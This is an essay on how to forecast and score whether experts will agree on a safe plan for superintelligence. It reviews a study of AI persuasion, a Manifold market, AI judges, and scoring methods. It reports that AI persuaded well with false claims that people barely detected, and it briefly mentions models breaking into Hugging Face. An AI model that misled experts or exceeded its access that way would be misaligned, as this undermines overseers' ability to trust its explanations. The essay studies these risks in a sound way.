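*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

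| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points after further coaching, in which 43 of them practised against the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser by 6.6 pence.

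The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

These were members of the public talking about policy, so the results may not carry over to AI researchers judging technical work. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later.

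If experts agree after hearing an AI's explanation, their agreement is evidence only to the extent that the AI would have failed to convince them of something false. Suppose an AI can convince 60% of experts that a safe plan is safe, and 50% that an unsafe plan is safe. Learning that it convinced a particular expert then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which would raise a sceptic's probability that the plan is safe from 1% to about 1.2%.

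To measure these rates, researchers could plant serious flaws in some of a set of safety plans, ask an AI to defend them all, and record how often experts accepted the plans with and without planted flaws. The same trial would also work for an AI that judges how a forecast question has resolved. Pollsters could also publish experts' answers from before and after the experts talked to the AI, and ask them again some months later, when most of the effect of mere persuasion should have worn off.

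## How to turn the question into a forecast that can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if people can later agree on what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives consensus a 35% chance scores 0.12 if none forms and 0.42 if one does. Scoring forecasts of expert consensus on AI first requires resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a question ends as yes, no or void. McCluskey tried to write such criteria for his Manifold question, and a better version would mostly fix problems in his.

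### McCluskey's market

Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and read the price as a probability. Its traders use a play currency called mana. The full title of McCluskey's question is *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* According to its page on Manifold, it works like this:

1. The clock starts when a separate question about the arrival of AGI resolves on Metaculus, another forecasting site. McCluskey settles his market one year later, or cancels it if no AI has met the Metaculus criteria by 2050.
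2. He asks three leading AI systems whether there is a clear plan for keeping further development safe, and whether at least 90% of leading developers accept it. The prompt tells them to read it as someone would have in March 2025, so that later changes in language don't alter the question.
3. The plan must be as specific as four past projects, such as Apollo, and two-thirds of well-informed people must accept its risks and see little to gain from delay. "Safe" here refers to the risk of AI causing large-scale death.
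4. He reads discussions among human experts to check that the AIs have summarised their opinions accurately.
5. He also looks at other prediction markets, expecting forecasts of p(doom) to fall if the answer is yes.

McCluskey has promised not to trade in the market himself.

In October 2025 the price was 35%, which was roughly the opinion of only ten traders with very little at stake. Their total volume was 965 mana, slightly less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user, so a single newcomer could have moved the price a long way. By comparison, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders and a volume of about 62,000 mana by June 2026. Among real-money markets that track risks such as bank failures, the median has $82,000 of trading, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*.

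### What the wording leaves open

Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher who has written many forecasting questions, guesses that 66% of AI questions on Manifold and 33% on Metaculus are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten percentage points. McCluskey's question is more carefully written than most, but it has one problem that comes from Metaculus and others of its own.

The inherited problem is the definition of AGI, from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). A copy of the question on Manifold lists four tests that a single system must pass:

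- a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a person
- assembling a detailed model car from written instructions
- at least 90% average accuracy on a broad set of exam questions, and 75% in every subject
- at least 90% accuracy on interview-level programming problems

A credible statement from the developer is also enough, and so is a majority vote by the question's author and two experts the author chooses.

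These tests could start McCluskey's year too late or too early. An AI that outperformed every human researcher but could not assemble a model car would not count, so superintelligence might arrive before the year began. An AI might also pass all four tests and still be unable to do most cognitive work. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on something like this, though there were only seven of them.

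The forecast date on Barnett's Metaculus question has also moved quickly, from October 2033 in October 2025 to 15 April 2030 by December 2026. If the newer estimate is right, McCluskey will settle his market in about April 2031, a year after AGI. The exact day could matter, but he doesn't specify when that year starts. Metaculus dates AGI from the first public description of the system, but its staff might take months to decide that the system qualifies, and he could count from either date.

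His expert group is even less clearly defined. It is "leading AI researchers and leading AIs" in the market's description, but "leading AI developers" plus the leaders of the most reputable safety organisations in the prompt. If "developers" means companies and there are six of them, 90% requires all six, so Zuckerberg alone could block a consensus. If it means individuals, the result depends on the mix of company researchers and safety leaders. Suppose 95% of company researchers accept a plan but only half of safety leaders do. A group of 90 company researchers and ten safety leaders would reach 90.5% and pass, while a group of 80 and 20 would reach 86% and fail. The rules also don't specify whether an AI model with a million running copies has one vote or a million.

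### AI systems as judges

AI systems are already fairly good at resolving ordinary forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions on topics such as court cases and government policy. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors, so the team estimated that the agents were about 95% accurate.

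Two of the four errors were questions that the AIs should have cancelled but answered anyway. The main agents, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions. About 8% of human-written questions on Metaculus need cancelling, and a question with terms as loose as McCluskey's is likely to need it. His judges would also have to weigh the opinions of a poorly defined group, which is much harder than looking up a court ruling.

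Using three judges helps less than it seems to, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With the formula for correlated opinions, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), three such judges count as

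3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 3 / 1.78 ≈ 1.7

independent ones. All nine count as about 2.2, and no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6. Even when the nine models agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli also found that the full panel did no better than its best single member, apart from a negligible 0.2-point lead in one test.

McCluskey's plan to use leading models may make this worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In March 2025 McCluskey expected his three judges to be DeepSeek R1 and two different models used through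 the search service Perplexity, so two of the three would have relied on the same search results.

The AI judges also have a conflict of interest. McCluskey counts leading AIs among those who must agree, so a judge may be reporting partly on its own opinion, and on a plan by the company that trained it. Human experts' discussions are a useful check if McCluskey reads them before he sees the AIs' verdict.

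For markets settled by an AI model, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, suggests recording the exact model version and prompt when the market opens. Traders then know how it will be settled, and nobody can later choose a model more likely to favor their side. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that this works only if other people can reproduce the model's decision. For McCluskey's question, a model from March 2025 would also be a poor judge of a technical plan written in 2031, and people might no longer be able to run it. He published his prompt and left the choice of models open, which is probably the better compromise, but it means that traders have to trust him.

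### Traders cannot collect after a catastrophe

Even with perfect judges, the price would be misleading, because a trader who dies in a catastrophe neither collects winnings nor suffers from a loss. Suppose that AGI arrives and the true probabilities are these:

| Outcome | Probability | Result for someone who buys YES at price *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, and people survive | 25% | Gains 1 − *p* |
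| No consensus, and people survive | 45% | Loses *p* |
| Catastrophe without consensus | 30% | Nothing to collect, and no use for the money |

The chance of consensus is 25%. But at a price of 25 cents, a buyer who ignores the third row expects to gain 0.25 × 75 − 0.45 × 25 = 7.5 cents per contract, so traders keep buying and the price rises. They stop when the expected gain and loss are equal:

0.25 × (1 − *p*) = 0.45 × *p*

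*p* = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The price therefore tends towards 36%, the probability of consensus if people survive. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on LessWrong, derives the general rule that a contract's break-even price is the probability of the event given that extinction doesn't happen first. Multiplying the price by the chance of surviving until the market settles gives the true probability, assuming that consensus and catastrophe don't both occur in that time.

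According to the LessWrong post, the effect is too small to profit from in most markets today, because the big real-money sites rarely offer contracts longer than a year. If the chance of extinction within the year is 3%, prices can be only about 3% too high. McCluskey's market is more exposed to the effect because it runs through the first year after AGI, which may be unusually dangerous. If his traders had reasoned this way and expected a 30% risk, their price of 35% would mean a true chance of about 25%. But the market has ten people playing for mana, so nobody can tell whether they reasoned this way.

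Only a catastrophe before the market settles has this effect. If experts agreed on a plan, the market paid out, and the plan killed everyone two years later, the question would still have resolved as yes. The question measures whether experts agree, so a forecaster who also wants to know whether they are right needs a separate question.

The falling p(doom) forecasts that McCluskey wants as confirmation are unreliable for a similar reason. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* points out that traders in such markets can't benefit from a yes, which makes the prices "mana-weighted polls". P(doom) would also fall without a plan, as people survive the periods they thought were risky. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first year after AGI and another 10% chance of it happening later, for a total of 20%. If everyone survives the first year, their estimate drops to about 11%.

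The economist Robin Hanson has suggested markets in tickets for shelters, which would be most valuable in the scenarios where ordinary contracts are worthless. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* finds the idea interesting but argues that the main obstacle is people's irrationality about extinction risks, which a market does little to correct. Shelter tickets also depend on some shelters working, which is doubtful against a hostile superintelligence.

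### Long waits and shorter questions

Long horizons weaken a market even if nobody expects a catastrophe. Suppose McCluskey's market used real money, a YES contract cost 35 cents, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, or about 24% from December 2026 to April 2031. To match that return, a YES contract would have to pay 43 cents on average, and a NO contract bought for 65 cents would have to pay 80. Anyone who put the chance of consensus between 20% and 43% would have no reason to trade, so the price could stay wrong for years.

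Linked, shorter-term questions avoid much of this. Each year, forecasters could predict whether AI researchers will accept a particular risk (Rohin Shah made a forecast of this kind in 2020), whether a frontier developer will have published a plan that covers superintelligence, and what share of a fixed panel will support the most popular plan. They could use each answer to update their long-term estimate and add to their track records. This takes many questions, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

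Some evidence suggests that breaking a question into smaller ones improves forecasts. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster work through smaller questions first, its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest, and the questions all resolved within three months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even the best short-term question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and worried experts, so annual questions can't replace the long-term one.

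Some of these questions have no official source for the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council", a group that gives its best judgment when nothing else can settle the matter. It also marks some questions as probably unresolvable and describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary. A council suits questions about expert consensus better than most, because they ask about the opinion of a defined group. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about safety practices, for example, the answers were the result. If organisers name the panel in advance, its vote is a fact that anyone can look up.

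### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

A panel vote can't settle the probability of catastrophe. *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's review of a 2022 forecasting contest, concludes that on such questions we have to trust people with good records to be honest when they have no incentive either way. Other researchers have tried to create an incentive for honesty.

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for accurately predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same. Organisers can also give the rewards right away, so forecasters don't have to live until the event to receive them.

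*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,284 people who made ten forecasts about matters such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all due within a month. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, a second could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them only by lottery.

| Group | People | Median error relative to the control group's average (lower is better) |
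|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |

On this main measure, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth. It did slightly worse when the researchers also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty.

The result is encouraging but covers only short, familiar questions. The method could fail if forecasters give an obvious answer because they expect everyone else to, if friends in different groups collude, or if someone ignores good evidence because others may not have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to address the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But large teams don't protect against an error that everyone shares. In *Improving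 Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nonetheless recommend the method for extinction risks. On those questions, a group of superforecasters would be rewarded for predicting other superforecasters' low estimates, and a group of worried experts for predicting other worried experts' high ones, so each group should include both kinds of people.

Self-resolving markets score forecasts without any outside answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which forecasters give their predictions one at a time, each seeing all the earlier ones. After each prediction, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last prediction is treated as the truth, and earlier forecasters earn more the further they moved the market towards it. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee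 instead.

The flat fee prevents a simple fraud. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability is 49%, and the next and final forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first reports 99%, the second will trust that and report about 99% too, so the first earns much more by lying than by telling the truth. If many forecasters with their own evidence report in between, they will probably correct the false report.

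Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Their proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of the others'. Neither assumption is close to true of AI experts. Srinivasan and colleagues say real tests are the most important next step.

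Markets that settle at their own final price have not had a real test. In the closest case, traders bet on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so the organisers paid traders at the final prices, and the market correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had believed that the real outcomes would decide their winnings, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out. The review describes a conventional market that settles at its own final price as a bubble, because nothing ties the price to reality. Reciprocal scoring has better evidence behind it and is the better choice for now.

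### An improved question

The version below keeps McCluskey's one-year deadline but replaces the Metaculus trigger and the AI judges with a fixed panel. The numbers are only examples.

**Within one year after AGI arrives, and before superintelligence exists, will at least two-thirds of a named expert panel support one published plan for building superintelligence?**

1. **Panel.** The organisers name 60 people before forecasting opens: 15 researchers at frontier developers (at most three from any company), 15 academic AI researchers, 15 people from independent safety organisations, and 15 specialists in other dangerous technologies. They also publish a reserve list for each group, and replace anyone who leaves it. Panel members may not bet on the question.
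2. **AGI and superintelligence.** The panel votes every three months on whether an AI exists that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and whether one exists that is far better than humans at essentially all of it. AGI arrives on the date of the first vote in which more than 30 members answer yes to the former, and the same majority decides the latter.
3. **Plan.** The plan must have been public for at least 60 days. It must cover every stage up to superintelligence, list the test results that would stop the work, and name who has the power to stop it.
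4. **Ballot.** Members vote in secret on whether developers should go ahead with the plan now or wait. They also estimate the probability that following it would lead to a catastrophe, meaning that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently takes control from people. A member supports the plan only by voting to go ahead and giving a probability of 1% or less.
5. **Yes.** At least 40 of the 60 members support the same plan, including at least eight from each group. A missing ballot counts as no support.
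6. **No.** A year passes after AGI arrives, or the panel votes that superintelligence exists, without such a result.
7. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophe as defined in rule 4 happens before the question ends as yes or no. This is a separate outcome, even if nobody is left to record it.
8. **Void.** The panel has not recognised AGI by the end of 2050.
9. **Disputes.** Three people named at the start, with no stake in any AI company, interpret the rules. They may consult AI systems but must publish the prompts and answers.

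The panel also votes on the best-known plans every January, starting before AGI, and the organisers publish all the totals. Forecasters can then predict next year's share and be scored within twelve months.

The choice of panel will affect the answer, but forecasters can see the names and allow for that. The 1% limit is also arbitrary, but the ballots record each member's probability, so readers can recount the votes using a limit of 0.1% or 5%, or a threshold of 90% of members.

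For the main question, each forecaster assumes that AGI arrives by 2050 and divides 100% among yes, no and catastrophe. Someone who answers 25% yes, 45% no and 30% catastrophe gives consensus a 36% chance if people survive (25 out of 70). If people do survive, the organisers apply the Brier score to the 36%, which gives 0.13 if the answer is no and 0.41 if it is yes. They score the 30% every year by reciprocal scoring, which compares it with the median forecast of a separate group that includes both sceptics and worried experts.

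## How to estimate the probability

In July 2020 Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, forecast when most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. The research organisation Ought published his reasoning and offered two $200 prizes, one for predicting how he would revise the forecast after reading comments and one for a comment that changed his thinking. Ought's *Competition*, which contains the exchange, is the fullest worked forecast of expert agreement on AI, and much of its reasoning also applies to agreement on a plan.

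### Shah's forecast

Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in universities. After each conversation he would answer three questions:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is unsolved, and that nobody should build a superintelligent AGI until somebody solves it?

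A majority exists once at least half of the people who pass the first test also pass the other two. In 2020, passing the second test meant understanding reward gaming, instrumental convergence, and the difficulty of teaching an AI what people value. In reward gaming, an AI scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AIs with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

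Researchers who pass all three tests agree to wait. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires experts to agree later that the wait can end, so Shah forecast an earlier, easier step.

He expected a warning event, an excellent paper, or a series of both to persuade influential researchers first, and their concern to spread through the field over the next 1 to 10 years. His median estimate was that AI would reach roughly human-level reasoning in 20 years, and he expected warning events a few years before that. His median estimate for agreement, if it came at all, was therefore also about 20 years.

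Shah reached 35% for "after 2100 or never" by adding three ways to miss the date:

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| No significant warning event happens before superintelligence, for example because AI improves too fast | 10% |
| Too few researchers change their minds, or consensus takes forever | 15% |
| AGI or the warnings come after 2100, or the safety community disappears first | 10% |

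He divided the rest into about 35% for the first 20 years and 30% from then until 2100. All this took him 30 minutes.

Several commenters thought a majority might already agree. One argued that counting only AGI researchers leaves out many prominent sceptics. The same commenter argued that people who accept that a problem exists will readily agree to fix it first, because they assume this will happen anyway. Of the 20 most-cited AI researchers, Jacob Pfau judged that nine did relevant work and guessed that seven of those would pass the third test. After noticing that he had left out researchers who did not understand the concerns, he cut his estimate to between a quarter and a third.

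Ethan Perez was less optimistic. He said agreement was common among researchers who trained AIs by reward, but almost absent among those who worked on language. In a list of the 100 most-cited language researchers, he recognised one who was probably sympathetic. Shah called this an important point he had not considered.

Another commenter suggested that fear and social pressure might change opinion in a "belief cascade". The commenter gave the example of offices closing suddenly early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the evidence had been available for some time. Shah replied that he had already allowed for this, since he expected compelling demonstrations to spread concern more than reasoned debate would. Agreement reached through a cascade could come sooner than his model implies, but it would be weaker evidence that the experts were right.

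The commenter also objected that the phrase "build superintelligent AGI" is ambiguous. If it covers all the basic research that might contribute to such a system, almost nobody would pass the third test, but if it means only the final training run, the commenter hoped that well over half would pass already.

After reading the comments, Shah raised the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and admitted his first figure had been far too confident. He also raised the chance of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%, partly because an Ought staff member had argued that a global catastrophe might come first.

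Nobody has carried out Shah's interviews, but later surveys suggest that the second test is harder than the third, as he and some of the commenters expected. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Even if all the others passed the third test, only 37% of experts would pass overall. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of the term, which is inconsistent with the 63% but also suggests that most experts don't know the concept.) Sandle reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that the third test may be easier, though people could favour a slowdown for other reasons, such as jobs.

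Field's experts were not the same group as Shah's 2,000, and they answered before the incidents of 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is a plausible warning event. If agreement came 1 to 10 years after that, it would come between 2027 and 2036, somewhat earlier than Shah's original median of about 2040.

### A simple delay model

Pfau also argued that, for the near future, forecasters should assign roughly the same chance each year to an event that triggers agreement. Shah answered that consensus takes time to build, so the probability should stay near zero at first and only then follow Pfau's pattern.

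Suppose that decisive evidence arrives at a constant rate of *h* per year, that experts then need *d* years to agree, and that the deadline is *T* years away. They meet the deadline only if the evidence arrives within the first *T* − *d* years. The chance that it doesn't is exp(−*h*(*T* − *d*)), so for *T* greater than *d*,

P(agreement in time) = 1 − exp(−*h*(*T* − *d*))

If *T* is no greater than *d*, the chance is zero. Setting *h* to 0.3 means about a 26% chance of decisive evidence in any one year. With that value and *d* = 3, the formula gives about 45% for a deadline five years away and 88% for ten. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

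The evidence might also show that every known plan is unsafe. To get the chance that experts agree on a plan, a forecaster has to multiply the 45% and the 88% by the probability that the evidence favours one. If that probability is 30%, also an invented figure, the results are 14% and 26%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years |
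|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 26% |
| Evidence arrives half as often (*h* = 0.15) | 8% | 20% |
| Evidence arrives twice as often (*h* = 0.6) | 21% | 30% |
| Experts take half as long to agree (*d* = 1.5) | 20% | 28% |
| Experts take twice as long to agree (*d* = 6) | 0% | 21% |
| Chance that evidence favours one plan is 15% | 7% | 13% |
| Chance that evidence favours one plan is 60% | 27% | 53% |

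If the deadline is close, the estimate depends mostly on whether experts have time to react. If it is at least ten years away, the chance that the evidence favours one plan matters most, because the final estimate cannot exceed that chance. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2040 should spend less time on how fast experts change their minds and more on whether any plan is likely to work.

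Anyone unsure of the deadline should calculate the chance of agreement for each possible date and average the results. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be 3 or 13 years away. Before allowing for whether the evidence favours a plan, the formula gives a chance of zero for 3 years and 95% for 13, so the correct figure is about 48%. Putting the average date of 8 years into the formula would wrongly give 78%. Forecasters disagree so much about dates that this mistake could easily be larger than any other in the calculation.

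Faster AI progress raises *h*, because researchers see more powerful systems sooner, but it also brings the deadline closer. If the pace doubles, so that *h* goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and *T* from 10 years to 5, the chance of agreement in time falls from 88% to 70%. If it doubles again, the chance is zero, because *T* is then 2.5 years and people still need three years to repeat experiments and argue about them. AI tools might shorten that delay, as computer-checked proofs have done in mathematics.

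The model's biggest weakness is that it treats all decisive evidence alike. Evidence of danger may well arrive about 0.3 times a year, since AI systems keep misbehaving in new ways. Evidence that a plan will work on a superintelligence is much harder to get. If it arrived a tenth as often, the ten-year figure would be 19% instead of 88%. If Irving is right that experts can't settle the main questions before it is too late, *h* is close to zero and the other inputs hardly matter.

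### Base rates and trends

The simplest alternative is to count how often experts have agreed in comparable cases. They approved a specific irreversible step in advance in only one of the eight historical cases described earlier, and the delays ranged from less than a year to 99 years. Those cases are a poor sample, so better evidence should easily outweigh this starting estimate.

One of Shah's commenters used Laplace's rule of succession to get a different base rate. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m*. The commenter started counting at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research plausibly began. By 2020 there had been 64 years without agreement, which gives a 13% chance of agreement in the following ten.

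Shah pointed out that one could equally start in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Shah considered the first real attempt to convince AI researchers. That leaves six years without agreement, which raises the chance to 59%. Neither starting point is clearly wrong, so a forecaster who uses the rule should report both estimates.

Trends use more recent information. Suppose a fixed panel of 60 experts votes each January, and support for the most popular plan grows from 12 members to 18 in a year. Opinion often spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds than the percentage. The odds grew from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of about 1.7. If they kept growing by that factor each year, support would reach two-thirds in about three more years and 90% in five to six.

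The estimate is fragile because it depends on six people. If only three of them had changed their votes, reaching two-thirds agreement would take about six years.

Median estimates of the chance of catastrophe show no clear trend. A survey of researchers who published at two leading conferences in 2015, quoted by a commenter in the discussion that Ought organised, found a median chance of 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues also found a median of 5%, on a slightly different question. Extrapolating from these two results would suggest no change, although AI improved enormously between the surveys. Citation networks may change even later than opinions, because researchers have to write and publish papers first.

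### What forecasting tournaments and panels have got right

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the 2022 contest that Scott Alexander reviewed. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. From June to October they made forecasts and worked in teams, with prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

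| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Differences over when AGI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore reduced the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six.

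Early results show that both groups forecast AI progress poorly. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

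If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But they all reflect the same surge in AI progress, so the true ratio is much smaller. Across all 38 questions, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, for instance. People who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about extinction as people who did badly, so their records give no reason to prefer either side's view of the long-term risk.

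Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving figures. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. A sensible way to forecast consensus is therefore to start from the trend in expert opinion, get several independent estimates and take the median.

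The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same kinds of people every month. Surveying a fixed group repeatedly shows how quickly individuals change their minds, which is the *d* in the delay model. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer.

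That is slow, given how much AI improved in those nine months. If experts change their minds about safety at a similar pace, a deadline three or four years away would be hard to meet without a dramatic event.

The panel also tends to expect AI progress to come later than it does. In the spring survey, its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed three weeks later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. An estimate of *T* taken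 from such a panel is therefore probably too long.

Forecasters seem to find people's reactions harder to predict than test scores, and expert consensus is a reaction, so a forecast of it should have a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, and it reached only about 0.6%. They also expected the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to be $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion.

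Panels can also confuse what people believe with what they expect others to believe. According to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error over a question about what others would believe. An organiser who wants to forecast consensus should ask about each separately. The answers could differ widely if many experts privately support a plan but think their colleagues oppose it.

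### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how probable one event is if another happens. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered several such questions. The main outcome they had to forecast was a threefold acceleration of AI progress, meaning that at some point before 2029, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement with older methods.

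| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Another condition, about day-long research tasks, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat people at those tasks by 2027. A good conditional question therefore needs to be about an event that forecasters are still unsure will happen.

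The two groups disagreed much more about how the acceleration would affect society. For four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

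The study had only 18 participants, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. But it suggests that the same test result could lead people to agree more on how fast AI will improve while leaving them just as divided on whether that is dangerous. A forecaster should not assume that agreement about speed will soon lead to agreement about danger, let alone about a plan.

### Trees of linked questions

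Forecasters can link several conditional questions into a tree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of a clear warning event by 2030. They put the chance that experts eventually agree on a plan at 30% if the event happens by then and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the chance of agreement should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 18%. If their first guess was 35%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

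Trees also help forecasters decide which events to watch. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure how informative a question is by how much uncertainty its answer is expected to remove:

value = *H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀)

Here *q* is the chance of the event, *p* is the current estimate of the final outcome, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the estimates if the event does or doesn't happen. The function *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures uncertainty. It is 1 when *x* is 50% and 0 when *x* is 0% or 100%.

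For the warning event above, the value is about 0.046, or 7% of the forecaster's total uncertainty of 0.68. An event that would raise the estimate from 18% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening removes less than 3% of the uncertainty on average. Dramatic events are therefore often less useful to watch for than more likely events with smaller effects.

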